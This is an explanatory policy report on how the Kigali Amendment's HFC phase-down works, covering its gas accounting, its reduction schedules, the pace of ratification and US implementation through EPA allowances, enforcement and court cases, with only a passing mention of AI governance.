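# The Kigali Amendment in practice: how the HFC phase-down has been carried out and checked, and what it suggests for AI rules

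## What HFCs are and what the Kigali Amendment requires

The Kigali Amendment is an international agreement to cut the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of man-made gases used mainly as refrigerants. It amends the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Governments adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it took effect on 1 January 2019. HFCs do no direct harm to ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. They account for about 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, and without controls they had been growing by more than 10% a year.

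The Amendment is an example of a borrowed regime, which is an existing treaty or organisation that governments use for a problem it was not created to handle. Placing AI rules under an existing treaty or organisation, as some people propose, would be another example.

### From CFCs to HFCs

Refrigerators and air conditioners used to run largely on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), whose chlorine destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. As the parties to the Montreal Protocol phased CFCs out, manufacturers turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) as a stopgap. HCFCs also contain chlorine but destroy much less ozone. In the treaty's tables, the common refrigerant HCFC-22 has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, compared with 1.0 for CFC-12. HFCs replaced HCFCs when those had to be phased out as well.

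HFCs contain hydrogen, fluorine and carbon, but no chlorine. Air conditioning and refrigeration account for over 80% of HFC consumption, as Du Toit (2023) noted in *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*. The rest goes into products such as insulating foam, fire protection systems, spray cans and inhalers.

HFCs warm the climate after they leak. Many stay in the air for years, absorbing infrared radiation on its way to space, as Liang, Rigby and colleagues (2022) explained in *Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a chapter of the scientific assessment prepared for the Protocol's parties. NOAA's *How has the protection of climate by the Montreal Protocol expanded* gives an atmospheric lifetime of 14 years for HFC-134a, a very common refrigerant, and 228 years for HFC-23.

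Scientists express the effect as a global warming potential (GWP), which is the warming influence of one kilogram of a gas over a century compared with that of one kilogram of carbon dioxide. Some HFCs have a lower GWP than the gases they replaced. The treaty lists CFC-12 at 10,900 and HFC-134a at 1,430, so a kilogram of HFC-134a leaking from a car air conditioner did far less harm to the climate than a kilogram of CFC-12. The problem was the amount of HFCs being used, which in 2016 was growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the agreement's tenth anniversary. HFCs were replacing the older gases, and people were buying more cooling appliances.

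The Protocol's parent agreement, the Vienna Convention, provides the legal basis for addressing a climate problem under an ozone treaty. Its parties undertook to protect health and the environment against "adverse effects" of changes to the ozone layer, and the definition of that term includes changes in climate (Centre for International Law, *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 2019). Using the Protocol was also practical, because substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs and the Protocol already had a working method for reducing the supply of a chemical. The Amendment states that existing commitments on HFCs under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) continue.

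### Adding different gases together

The Amendment lists 18 HFCs, with GWPs that run from 53 to 14,800. A limit in plain tonnes would make little sense for such a mixture, so parties count in CO2-equivalent (CO2e), which is the mass of each gas multiplied by its GWP. The values to use are in the treaty itself, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) reproduces in full. For two of the gases the sums are:

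- 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a × 1,430 = 1.43 million tonnes CO2e
- 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23 × 14,800 = 14.8 million tonnes CO2e

The same mass of gas counts for about ten times as much in the second case. Newer research has changed both GWPs slightly, to 1,470 and 14,700 according to NOAA. Parties must keep using the listed values until they agree to change them, so a country's official total changes only when its trade in the gases changes.

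Because the limits are set in CO2e, a country can also meet them without selling less refrigerant. R-410A, a widely used blend, is half HFC-32 (GWP 675) and half HFC-125 (GWP 3,500), so its GWP is about 2,090. Replacing 1,000 tonnes of R-410A with 1,000 tonnes of pure HFC-32 would cut the CO2e figure for that refrigerant by about two-thirds.

### What counts as consumption

A party is a state or regional organisation that has agreed to be bound by a treaty, and the Montreal Protocol has 198. The HFC limits bind only the parties that have also ratified the Kigali Amendment. Article 5 parties, named after Article 5 of the Protocol, are in effect developing countries. Formally, they are parties whose annual consumption of ozone-depleting substances was under 0.3 kilograms per person on the date the Protocol took effect for them. They have later deadlines and can draw on the Multilateral Fund,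 the Protocol's source of finance.

The Ozone Secretariat's text of *Article 1* defines production as the amount of a gas that a country makes, minus what it destroys with an approved technology and what factories use up entirely as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. If a country makes 10,000 tonnes of an HFC in a year, destroys 500 and turns 1,500 into other chemicals, its production is 8,000 tonnes. If it also imports 1,000 tonnes and exports 3,000, its consumption is 6,000 tonnes.

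Consumption measures how much new gas enters a national market, not how much escapes into the air. It also omits gas inside manufactured products, which the definition of a controlled substance excludes. Refrigerant shipped across a border in a cylinder therefore counts as an import, but refrigerant already inside an imported air conditioner does not.

Most of the HFCs a country consumes go into equipment and foam, forming a stock, called a bank, that can leak for years. Liang and colleagues put the delay between manufacture and emission at months to decades, depending on the use. A country could end all production and imports and still have HFC emissions for a long time, unless someone recovered the gas from old machines.

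### The schedule of cuts

Each party's limit is a percentage of its own baseline, which it calculates from past years. For most developed countries, the baseline is their average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 plus 15% of their earlier baseline for HCFCs, all in CO2e. The HCFC share left room for HFCs to replace the HCFCs still in use. Developing countries use later years and a larger HCFC share. Countries that manufacture HFCs also have a corresponding baseline and limit for production.

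| Group | First limit | Intermediate cuts from baseline | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% from 2036 |
| Article 5 Group 1 | Freeze at baseline in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% from 2045 |
| Article 5 Group 2 | Freeze at baseline in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% from 2047 |

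A developed country with a baseline of 100 million tonnes of CO2e could consume up to 90 million tonnes a year from 2019, 60 million from 2024 and 15 million from 2036.

Group 2 consists of ten countries with very hot climates, where some of the substitutes available in 2016 worked less well. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* names them: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All other developing countries, including China, are in Group 1. The same decision gave five countries in the developed group (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) a more generous baseline and smaller initial cuts of 5% in 2020 and 35% in 2025. From 2029 they follow the same percentages as the other developed countries.

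No group of countries has to cut HFCs to zero, which is why the agreement is a phase-down and not a phase-out. A UN Environment Programme fact sheet attributes this to a few markets where some use of high-GWP HFCs may have to continue. The parties can also exempt particular uses, and there is a separate exemption for countries with high temperatures.

### Two kinds of duty

The limits in the table apply to the supply of HFCs. To keep to them, a government has to know how much HFC its firms make, import and export, so each party must also license HFC imports and exports and report its data every year. Comparing a party's figures with its limits shows whether it has complied.

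That approach does not work well for HFC-23. The limits cover the gas, and some of it is used, but most of it forms as an unwanted by-product when factories make HCFC-22, so it can reach the air without anyone buying or selling it. Phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant does not remove the source, because factories still make large amounts of HCFC-22 as feedstock, which the definition of production excludes.

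The negotiators therefore wrote a second duty for HFC-23 alone. Since 1 January 2020, each party that manufactures HCFCs or HFCs has had to ensure that HFC-23 emissions from every facility that makes them are "destroyed to the extent practicable using technology approved by the Parties" within the same twelve-month period. This means a plant should capture the gas and break it down before it escapes.

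This duty has no baseline or percentage, and the Amendment does not define "practicable". A plant that destroys 99% of its HFC-23 and one that destroys much less could both claim to have done what was practicable, and an outsider would need to know about the equipment, its cost and its running time to judge their claims. The reporting rules are stricter. Each party must send the Secretariat yearly emissions for each facility, including equipment leaks, releases from process vents and whatever passes through the destruction device, but not gas captured for use, destruction or storage. A government can hardly supply these figures without good measurements inside the factory, and errors in those measurements do not show up in customs records.

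### Four measures of success

The success of the Amendment can mean at least four things, and a party can do well on one and badly on another.

Legal commitment is the easiest thing to establish. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Ratification shows which rules a country has accepted, but it shows little about how much HFC the country uses. For example, a Group 2 country that has ratified can increase its consumption every year until 2028 without breaking any limit.

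Reported supply is the production and consumption that governments declare, and it determines whether they have kept to the schedule. World totals peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Secretariat's anniversary note. The European Union had cut consumption by 72% from its baseline by 2024, when the Amendment required a 40% cut, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), an earlier draft of the same note. But these figures come from governments' own records and don't include smuggled gas or leaks from the bank.

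Actual emissions are the gases that reach the atmosphere. Researchers can estimate them by adding up data on factories, sales and equipment (reported emissions), or by working back from concentrations in the air (observed emissions). The two estimates can change differently from supply and from each other. Liang and colleagues found that total observed HFC emissions were 19% higher in 2020 than in 2016, although most developed countries had started their cuts in 2019. This increase is not evidence of cheating, because developing countries had no limits yet and old equipment was still leaking. The gap between observed and reported emissions of HFC-23 is harder to explain. For 2019, the same chapter gives observed emissions of about 17,200 tonnes, compared with an estimate of 2,200 tonnes based on reports and national destruction programmes. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties were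 still discussing that discrepancy when they met in Kigali in November 2026.

Avoided warming is the Amendment's purpose and the hardest of the four to estimate. The usual projection is up to 0.5°C by 2100, compared with a world without the Amendment. That world can't be observed, so the figure depends on assumptions about how fast HFC use would have grown and what governments would have done anyway. Observed emissions in 2017–2019, for example, were about 20% below what an earlier assessment had projected for a world without the new controls. Liang and colleagues thought it too early to link this directly to the Amendment, whose first cuts began only in 2019, and pointed instead to lower reported consumption in several countries that had introduced their own regulations.

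## How fast countries joined the Amendment

Delegates adopted the Amendment in October 2016, but this did not bind their countries. Each government then had to ratify it by depositing a formal document with the United Nations, usually after getting approval at home. Some governments call this step "acceptance" or "approval", but the effect is the same.

The Amendment was to take effect on 1 January 2019 if at least 20 parties had ratified it by then. The European Union's own ratification would not count in addition to those of its member states. Mali ratified first, on 31 March 2017. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2017) reported that Sweden and Trinidad and Tobago brought the total to 21 on 17 November 2017. This met the condition more than 13 months early, and three days later the United Nations confirmed the start date in a formal notice to governments, *Amendment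 to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017).

On 1 January 2019 the new rules applied only to the 65 parties that had ratified the Amendment. For a country that joins later, they take effect 90 days after it deposits its ratification document. A government can apply them provisionally before then, as Spain did from January 2022, almost 17 months before its formal acceptance.

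### The count since 2017

The totals below for 2017 to 2022 come from adding up the dated ratifications in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025), which lists every ratification up to 31 October 2025. The next three figures are the counts the parties recorded at their annual meetings, in *Decision XXXV/25* (2023), *Decision XXXVI/21* (2024) and *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). The July 2026 figure comes from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), a report on the mid-year negotiating session, and the last figure comes from allAfrica.

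| Date | Parties that had ratified |
|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 23 |
| End of 2018 | 65 |
| End of 2019 | 91 |
| End of 2020 | 112 |
| End of 2021 | 129 |
| End of 2022 | 146 |
| October 2023 | 155 |
| November 2024 | 160 |
| November 2025 | 169 |
| July 2026 | 173 |
| November 2026 | 176 |

Forty-two parties joined in 2018, more than in any other year. No more than nine have joined in any year since 2023. The seven newest parties, which all joined after October 2025, are Azerbaijan, Haiti, Israel, Madagascar, Malta, Mauritania and South Sudan.

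### Compared with earlier amendments

The Protocol's four earlier amendments, agreed in London (1990), Copenhagen (1992), Montreal (1997) and Beijing (1999), now have 197 parties each. In July 2026 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin described Kigali as lagging behind them. Some had hoped that every party would join in the anniversary year, but many participants at that month's meeting privately doubted it.

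Kigali has fewer members than the other amendments, but they have had decades longer to gain theirs. It is fairer to compare the amendments at the same age. The parties used to record running totals in their decisions, so most of the figures are available in *Decision XII/7* (2000), *Decision XIV/1* (2002), *Decision XVI/1* (2004), *Decision XVIII/6* (2006), *Decision XIX/1* (2007) and *Decision XXI/1* (2009). The totals are dated within about five months of each anniversary.

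| Amendment | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | – | – | – | 142 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | – | – | – | 142 |
| Montreal, 1997 | 46 | 84 | 121 | 157 |
| Beijing, 1999 | 41 | 84 | 118 | 160 |
| Kigali, 2016 | 87 | 127 | 155 | 175 |

After three years, the Kigali Amendment had about twice as many members as the Montreal and Beijing amendments had at the same point. By year ten, its lead had narrowed. Part of the remaining lead comes from growth in the Protocol's membership since the earlier amendments, but Kigali is still ahead as a share of all parties, with 88% after ten years compared with 82% for both Montreal and Beijing.

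The Beijing Amendment also started late, on 25 February 2002 instead of the planned 1 January 2001. By the end of November 2000, only one party had ratified it. One likely reason for the difference from Kigali is that governments had several ozone amendments to ratify at once around 2000, but only one in 2016. By 2016 they also had long experience of running the Protocol's controls.

The four earlier amendments each took years to gain their last members. All 197 parties had ratified the London and Copenhagen amendments by November 2012, 22 and 20 years after their adoption, according to *Decision XXIV/1* (2012). The UN's *Status of Ratification* (2014) table shows that the Montreal and Beijing amendments had reached 197 by December 2014. Mauritania, the last to ratify Beijing, joined Kigali only at the end of 2025. If Kigali took as long as Beijing, the quickest of the four, the last party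 would ratify in about 2031.

### The states still outside

The parties that had ratified by October 2026 contained over 92% of the world's population, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Twenty-two parties had not joined by mid-November. The more important ones include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. The others include Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Myanmar, Yemen, Jamaica and Monaco.

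AllAfrica names all 22 countries that have not ratified but gives no reasons, and the treaty does not require governments to give any. Their circumstances suggest some possible reasons. Iran, Iraq and Qatar belong to the hot-climate group, whose first limit applies in 2028, so they have lost little by waiting. Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and Myanmar have all had wars in recent years, which may have made ratification a lower priority. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan are harder to explain, because the parties gave both a gentler schedule in 2016. That schedule has required a 35% cut since 2025, so they would have to meet it almost as soon as they joined.

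### What drove countries to join

Money, lenient deadlines and the threat of a trade ban could each have persuaded governments to ratify. The evidence for all three is indirect, because it is mostly a record of which countries joined and when.

Developing countries can get help from the Multilateral Fund. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage plans for cutting HFCs in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million according to the Ozone Secretariat, or about $1.9 million per country. Negotiators connect this money with ratification. In July 2026 the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), an expert body that estimates what the fund will need, conceded to Japan that it had been optimistic in assuming that all 19 developing countries it counted as outside the amendment would join. Iran, itself outside, prompted the panel to check that its estimates covered every such country.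 The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that the missing ratifications made it hard to know how many national plans to budget for.

This suggests that governments expect money to follow ratification, but it does not show that money caused them to ratify. Developed countries joined even though they pay into the fund, and most of the 22 countries that have not joined are developing countries with the prospect of support if they did.

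The later deadlines made it easy for developing countries to ratify early. Of the first 65 parties, 37 were developing countries with no limit to meet before 2024, including the first five to ratify (Mali, Micronesia, the Marshall Islands, Rwanda and Palau). But late deadlines also make it easy to wait. The ten hot-climate countries have the most time, and none of them was among the first 65. India joined in September 2021. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan followed between April 2024 and October 2025, as their 2028 freeze came closer. Those months also fall within 2024–2026, the years that determine their baselines, so the governments may have wanted their licensing and records in order. On this evidence, the deadlines explain when countries ratified better than they explain the decision to ratify.

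The trade ban is the only one of the three that penalises countries for staying out. From 1 January 2033, parties must not trade HFCs with non-parties. For this purpose, the Protocol treats a state as a non-party if it has not accepted the controls on the gas in question, so the ban would apply to a country that belongs to the Protocol but has not ratified Kigali. The negotiators made the ban depend on 70 ratifications. Not counting the EU's own, the 70th came in April 2019. The United Nations notice of 2017 also gives 2033 as the date for the ban.

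A country that imports all its refrigerant would have a strong reason to join before the trade ban starts in 2033, and the reason grows as more potential suppliers ratify. The parties have also shown that they will restrict trade. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, their first such suspension. Still, most of the 176 members joined a decade or more before the ban could affect them, and no government has cited the 2033 date as a reason for ratifying. The ban may matter more for the 22 countries that have not yet joined.

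### What the count leaves out

Each ratification counts equally toward the total, whether it comes from Tuvalu or from China, which joined in June 2021. A ratification may not cover all of a party's territory. China's acceptance left out Hong Kong, Denmark's left out Greenland and New Zealand's left out Tokelau, according to the United Nations' *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal*, the French version of its status list.

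The count also leaves out cuts by countries that had not yet ratified, so it does not distinguish them from states with no controls. The EU has regulated fluorinated greenhouse gases since 2006. In 2014, two years before the Amendment, it adopted a new regulation with its own phase-down of HFCs, which applies in every member state. Italy ratified only in May 2022, Spain in June 2023 and Malta at the end of 2025, but their firms were already under EU limits. Malta reported its HFC data as part of the EU's combined total, and the bloc was well on track, according to *Looking back on 2025* by the International Institute of Refrigeration, an intergovernmental body. In 2020, the United States also passed a law to cut HFCs, two years before it ratified.

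The number of parties at the start of 2019, 65, was evidence of political support, but it showed very little about how much the Amendment would reduce HFC use that year. Of those parties, 37 had no limit yet, and another 23 were the EU and countries that were then members, which already had to follow EU rules. The other five were Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland.

Early membership also does not guarantee compliance with the rest of the Protocol. North Korea was among the first ten parties to ratify Kigali, in September 2017, but it lost its HCFC trading rights eight years later.

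### Joining after the deadline

A country that ratifies late does not get a later schedule. Madagascar deposited its ratification on 10 August 2026 and the Amendment took effect there on 8 November, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). The freeze for its group had begun in 2024, so it applied to Madagascar immediately, although a freeze at the baseline is the mildest limit in the treaty.

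Azerbaijan's case is more difficult. It ratified the Amendment in late 2025, and the Amendment took effect for it in 2026. The IIR listed it among the developing countries with a 2024 freeze, but Azerbaijan's request to the other parties concerns the rules for developed countries, whose ordinary schedule already requires a 40% cut.

In July 2026 Azerbaijan asked the parties to consider applying the gentler schedule that Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states received in 2016. Its baseline includes 25% of a country's earlier HCFC baseline instead of 15%. Suppose a country consumed an average of 1 million tonnes CO2e of HFCs in 2011–2013, and its HCFC baseline was also 1 million tonnes CO2e. Its limits for 2026 would be:

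- Ordinary schedule: (1 + 0.15) × 60% = 0.69 million tonnes
- Gentler schedule: (1 + 0.25) × 65% = 0.81 million tonnes

The second limit is about 18% higher. From 2029 the percentages are the same, but the country's limit would still be about 9% higher because of the larger baseline.

Azerbaijan argued that joining in 2026 created practical problems because it had to establish a baseline, set up regulations and work out the order in which to apply the controls. The baseline requires figures from 2011–2013, when the Protocol did not yet control HFCs. A government that has only just begun licensing imports also cannot spread a 40% cut over several years the way countries that joined in 2017 or 2018 could.

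Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Bahrain supported the request. Canada, the United States and the EU were willing to discuss it but wanted to know the reasons, the data behind it and what difference it would make in practice. Canada also recalled that Azerbaijan had made a similar proposal in 2019, so its terms were in question for years before Azerbaijan ratified. There is no clear test for deciding such a request, because the countries on the gentler schedule in 2016 had largely put themselves forward, without having to meet objective criteria.

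If the parties agree to the request, other governments may conclude that they can hold out for better terms. If they refuse, Azerbaijan could be in breach almost as soon as it has joined, which would do little to encourage the remaining states to join. The working group did not decide, and sent the request to the November meeting in Kigali.

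## The United States: domestic law in 2020, ratification in 2022

The United States began to limit HFCs ten months before it ratified the Kigali Amendment. It acted under a domestic law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of December 2020, which has nearly the same list of gases as the Amendment and the same percentage cuts. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies the limits by giving firms allowances, which are permits to make or import a set quantity of HFCs in a given year. Reported consumption has stayed under the national cap every year since 2022. However, firms built up large stocks before the limits began, and in 2026 EPA relaxed a separate set of rules on new equipment.

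### From the AIM Act to ratification

A group of Republicans asked President Trump to send the Amendment to the Senate during his first term, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). Congress did not have to wait for the treaty to pass a domestic law, and it included the AIM Act in a large spending bill that became law on 27 December 2020. EPA published the rule creating the allowance system in October 2021, and the first allowances were for 2022.

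President Biden sent the Amendment to the Senate on 16 November 2021 (U.S. Senate treaty records). The Senate approved it on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the required two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, 2022). Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour, and all 27 opponents were Republicans. Biden signed the ratification document on 26 October (White House, 2022), and the United States deposited it on 31 October (IIR, *US ratifies the Kigali Amendment*). The treaty's limits applied to the country from January 2023.

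The Senate declared that the Amendment is not "self-executing", meaning it needs a domestic law to carry it out. That law already existed, so the National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022) predicted that the vote would have little direct legal effect at home.

Senators also voted 96 to 0 to add a declaration that China is not a developing country. They required the Secretary of State to propose removing China from the Protocol's list of developing countries, but China still has the deadlines set for developing countries. Senator Dan Sullivan, who sponsored this addition, then voted against the treaty.

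### Why industry and both parties supported it

Supporters in the Senate talked about jobs and exports at least as much as the climate. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, said ratification would open foreign markets to American firms and give them an advantage over Chinese competitors, which he said were behind in developing alternatives to HFCs. The State Department forecast 33,000 new manufacturing jobs and $12.5 billion of investment over ten years, according to IIR's *US Senate votes to ratify the Kigali Amendment*. The Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), the trade association for American equipment makers, gave similar reasons in a statement quoted in HRAI's *US Senate Ratifies Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*.

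These predictions came from people who wanted the treaty to pass, but some companies did have a commercial interest in it. Honeywell and Chemours, which received the most allowances, also sold newer refrigerants with low GWPs. A gradual phase-down would increase demand for those products and give firms years to change their factories. Exporters also faced a risk if the United States stayed outside the treaty, which bans HFC trade with non-parties from 2033.

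For some Republicans, the existing law made ratification easier to accept. Shelley Moore Capito, then the senior Republican on the Senate's environment committee, voted for ratification. She argued in *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (Capito, 2022) that the AIM Act already gave EPA all the authority it needed and that the treaty would add none. John Barrasso, who had chaired the committee when it handled the AIM Act, voted against ratification.

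### How EPA divides the allowances

EPA starts from a national baseline, which follows the treaty's formula for developed countries. Under the AIM Act, the HCFC part of the consumption baseline is 15% of the country's 1989 HCFC consumption plus 0.42% of its 1989 CFC consumption, as the D.C. Circuit's *IGas Holdings, Inc., et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) explains. The formula counts CFCs because the Protocol's HCFC baseline for developed countries includes 2.8% of their 1989 CFC consumption, and 15% of 2.8% is 0.42%.

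The current baseline is about 302.5 million tonnes CO2e for consumption and 382.5 million for production. The caps follow the treaty's percentages, starting at 90% of the baseline in 2022 and falling to 15% by 2036. For 2026, EPA (2025) set the caps at 181.5 million tonnes for consumption and 229.5 million for production.

Before dividing up the rest, EPA sets aside allowances for a few uses that Congress protected, such as medical inhalers and semiconductor manufacturing. Each remaining firm's allocation then depends mainly on its past market share:

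1. EPA takes the firm's three highest years of production or consumption between 2011 and 2019 and averages them.
2. It divides that average by the sum of all firms' averages.
3. It multiplies the resulting share by the number of allowances available.

A firm whose average makes up 5% of the total gets 5% of the available allowances. EPA also gives some allowances to firms that entered the market in 2022.

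One allowance covers one tonne of CO2e. Importing a tonne of HFC-134a takes 1,430 allowances, while a tonne of HFC-32 takes 675. Importers need only consumption allowances, but manufacturers must use both a production and a consumption allowance for each tonne of CO2e they make, according to EPA's *HFC Allowances*. Allowances expire at the end of the year. Firms can transfer them to one another, but EPA cancels additional allowances equal to 5% of the amount transferred.

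National Refrigerants, the second-largest importer in 2024, is an example of how that year's cut affected a firm. Its 2023 allocation is from EPA's *HFC Data Hub*, and its other figures are from EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026).

| Million tonnes CO2e | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National consumption cap | 273.5 | 181.5 | −33.6% |
| Allowances issued to National Refrigerants | 19.81 | 12.78 | −35.5% |
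| Allowances it used for imports | 20.32 | 13.10 | −35.5% |

The 2024 step put the cap 40% below the baseline but only about a third below the 2023 cap, which was 90% of the baseline. National Refrigerants' allocation fell slightly more because its share of the total dropped from 7.2% to 7.0%. In both years it used more allowances than EPA had first issued to it, which firms can do by acquiring others' allowances or successfully requesting extra ones.

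If the firm had used its original allocation only for R-410A, the common air-conditioning blend, it could have imported about 9,500 tonnes in 2023 and 6,100 tonnes in 2024. The 2024 allocation would have covered about 18,900 tonnes of pure HFC-32. The system therefore gives firms a reason to switch to gases with lower GWPs, but they can't switch all at once. Air conditioners built for R-410A are not designed for HFC-32, which is mildly flammable, and their owners still need R-410A for repairs.

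### How officials check imports

An importer must use its allowances when the gas enters the country. EPA works with US Customs and Border Protection, which can refuse entry to a shipment. Officials can also seize illegal gas, or make the importer destroy it or send it back at its own expense. Some imports, such as used HFCs imported for destruction, do not need ordinary allowances. Importers must petition for approval to bring these in, a process that EPA designed to reduce fraud.

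EPA had also planned to track HFCs after they left the port. Its 2021 rule included a tracking system, with QR codes on containers, and a ban on disposable cylinders. In June 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to EPA rules, struck down both measures in *Heating, Air Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA*. The court held that the parts of the AIM Act EPA had relied on did not authorise them. The caps and allowances stayed in force, but EPA lost a tool that could have helped buyers and inspectors tell legal cylinders from smuggled ones. It now depends more on border checks and firms' own reports.

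### Results against the cap

Consumption was 93–95% of the cap in each of the first four years. EPA's figures for 2025 are preliminary.

| Million tonnes CO2e | Consumption | Consumption cap | Production | Production cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 255.4 | 273.5 | 180.4 | 344.3 |
| 2023 | 255.3 | 273.5 | 163.8 | 344.3 |
| 2024 | 171.8 | 181.5 | 125.7 | 229.5 |
| 2025 | 170.1 | 181.5 | 134.5 | 229.5 |

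Production was only 48–59% of its cap. Manufacturers need both production and consumption allowances, and the consumption cap is lower, so consumption allowances run out first. The low production figure therefore doesn't show that factories have cut much more than they had to.

These totals follow the AIM Act's definition of consumption, which includes trade in used HFCs. The Montreal Protocol's definition excludes it, so the figure the government reports under the treaty can differ slightly. EPA's *Expanded HFC Data* (2025) gives both figures.

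Firms prepared for the limits by stockpiling. New supply of HFCs, which EPA measured in almost the same way before 2022, rose from 309 million tonnes CO2e in 2020 to 461 million in 2021, the last year without a cap. At the end of 2022, firms reported stocks of 380.3 million tonnes, about 18 months of consumption. They can use this gas in any later year without new allowances.

Stocks fell by 31.8 million tonnes in 2023 and 61.7 million in 2024. Adding these amounts to consumption gives a rough estimate of the gas available to users, which was 287 million tonnes in 2023 and 234 million in 2024. By this measure, supply fell by about 19% in 2024, while consumption fell by 33%. In 2025 stocks fell by only 8.3 million tonnes, and the estimated supply dropped to 178 million. The stockpile seems to have delayed much of the 2024 cut by about a year.

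The accuracy of this estimate depends on inventory data that the firms report themselves. EPA first reported end-of-2023 stocks of 378.3 million tonnes and later revised the figure to 348.5 million. The totals exclude stocks held by businesses that don't have to report them.

In 2024, EPA found cylinders of R-410A selling for one-third of the expected price, even though the cap had just fallen by a third. Large stocks could explain this, but so could illegal imports.

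Users also get HFCs inside imported air conditioners and refrigerators, and neither the cap nor the treaty's limits count this gas. EPA believes the United States imports more of this equipment than it exports, but does not know the exact amounts. Using a model, EPA estimated that demand for HFCs in 2024 and 2025 was higher than the cap, and suggested that stocks and imported equipment may have made up the difference.

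### Blocked shipments and penalties

In the 2022 fiscal year, EPA and customs officials stopped illegal imports equal to more than 889,000 tonnes CO2e, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This was about 0.3% of that year's consumption cap. Over another period of about a year, officials turned away approximately 25 shipments, according to EPA. In one case, Resonac America illegally imported 2.8 tonnes of HFC-23, which ACHR News said had a warming effect equal to nearly 41,700 tonnes of CO2. None of these figures measures how much illegal gas got past the border.

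Fines have often been small. In a group of settlements that EPA announced in September 2024, the companies paid a total of $115,551. By June 2025, EPA's *Enforcement of the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020* listed 12 civil settlements, seven of them under a simplified procedure for minor first offences.

For a firm that depends on HFC imports, losing allowances could be more serious than a fine. EPA can cancel or withhold a firm's allowances, or give them to other firms. It has used these penalties against established companies as well as small importers. IGas Holdings, the largest importer, brought in more gas than it had allowances for at some point in 2024, and Honeywell did so in 2022. EPA responded to such cases with allowance penalties, enforcement action or both.

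The first criminal prosecution began in March 2024, when federal agents arrested Michael Hart of San Diego. Prosecutors charged him with smuggling refrigerants from Mexico and selling them for profit (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, *San Diego Man is First in Nation to be Charged with Smuggling*, 2024). He had advertised HFCs on Facebook Marketplace and OfferUp, and he pleaded guilty that September (Bloomberg Law, *San Diego Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling Polluting Refrigerants*, 2024). The court sentenced him to ten days in jail, which he had already served, and ordered him to pay $1,500 to cover the destruction of ten boxes of refrigerant, according to SDNews. The case showed that smugglers could be prosecuted, but the sentence was unlikely to deter larger smugglers.

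### The fight over market shares

EPA divides allowances by past sales, so firms that grew after 2019 get fewer than they would if it used more recent sales. IGas asked the D.C. Circuit to reject the method for 2024–2028 because it ignored sales in 2020. EPA answered that the pandemic had distorted the market that year and that firms expecting the AIM Act might have stockpiled. It also said that changing which years of sales it used would disrupt the market without any environmental benefit that it knew of.

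A second company, RMS of Georgia, which trades as Choice Refrigerants, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its lawmaking power to EPA by giving the agency so much freedom to choose who received allowances. The company said that EPA's allocation method had given more than 20% of its market share to others, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*.

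The court rejected both challenges on 1 August 2025. It held that Congress had given EPA enough guidance, partly because the AIM Act followed earlier allowance programmes for CFCs and HCFCs. It also held that EPA's choice of years was reasonable. AHRI and another industry association had joined the case on EPA's side.

The constitutional claim could have ended the whole allowance system. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that if EPA lost its power to issue allowances, the law would ban all production and imports. But the judges thought the cap would fall too, because Congress would never have passed it without a way to distribute allowances. The United States would then have been bound by the treaty's limits with no allowance system to enforce them at home. This outcome became much less likely on 22 June 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear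 the company's appeal.

### Treaty duties and domestic rules in late 2026

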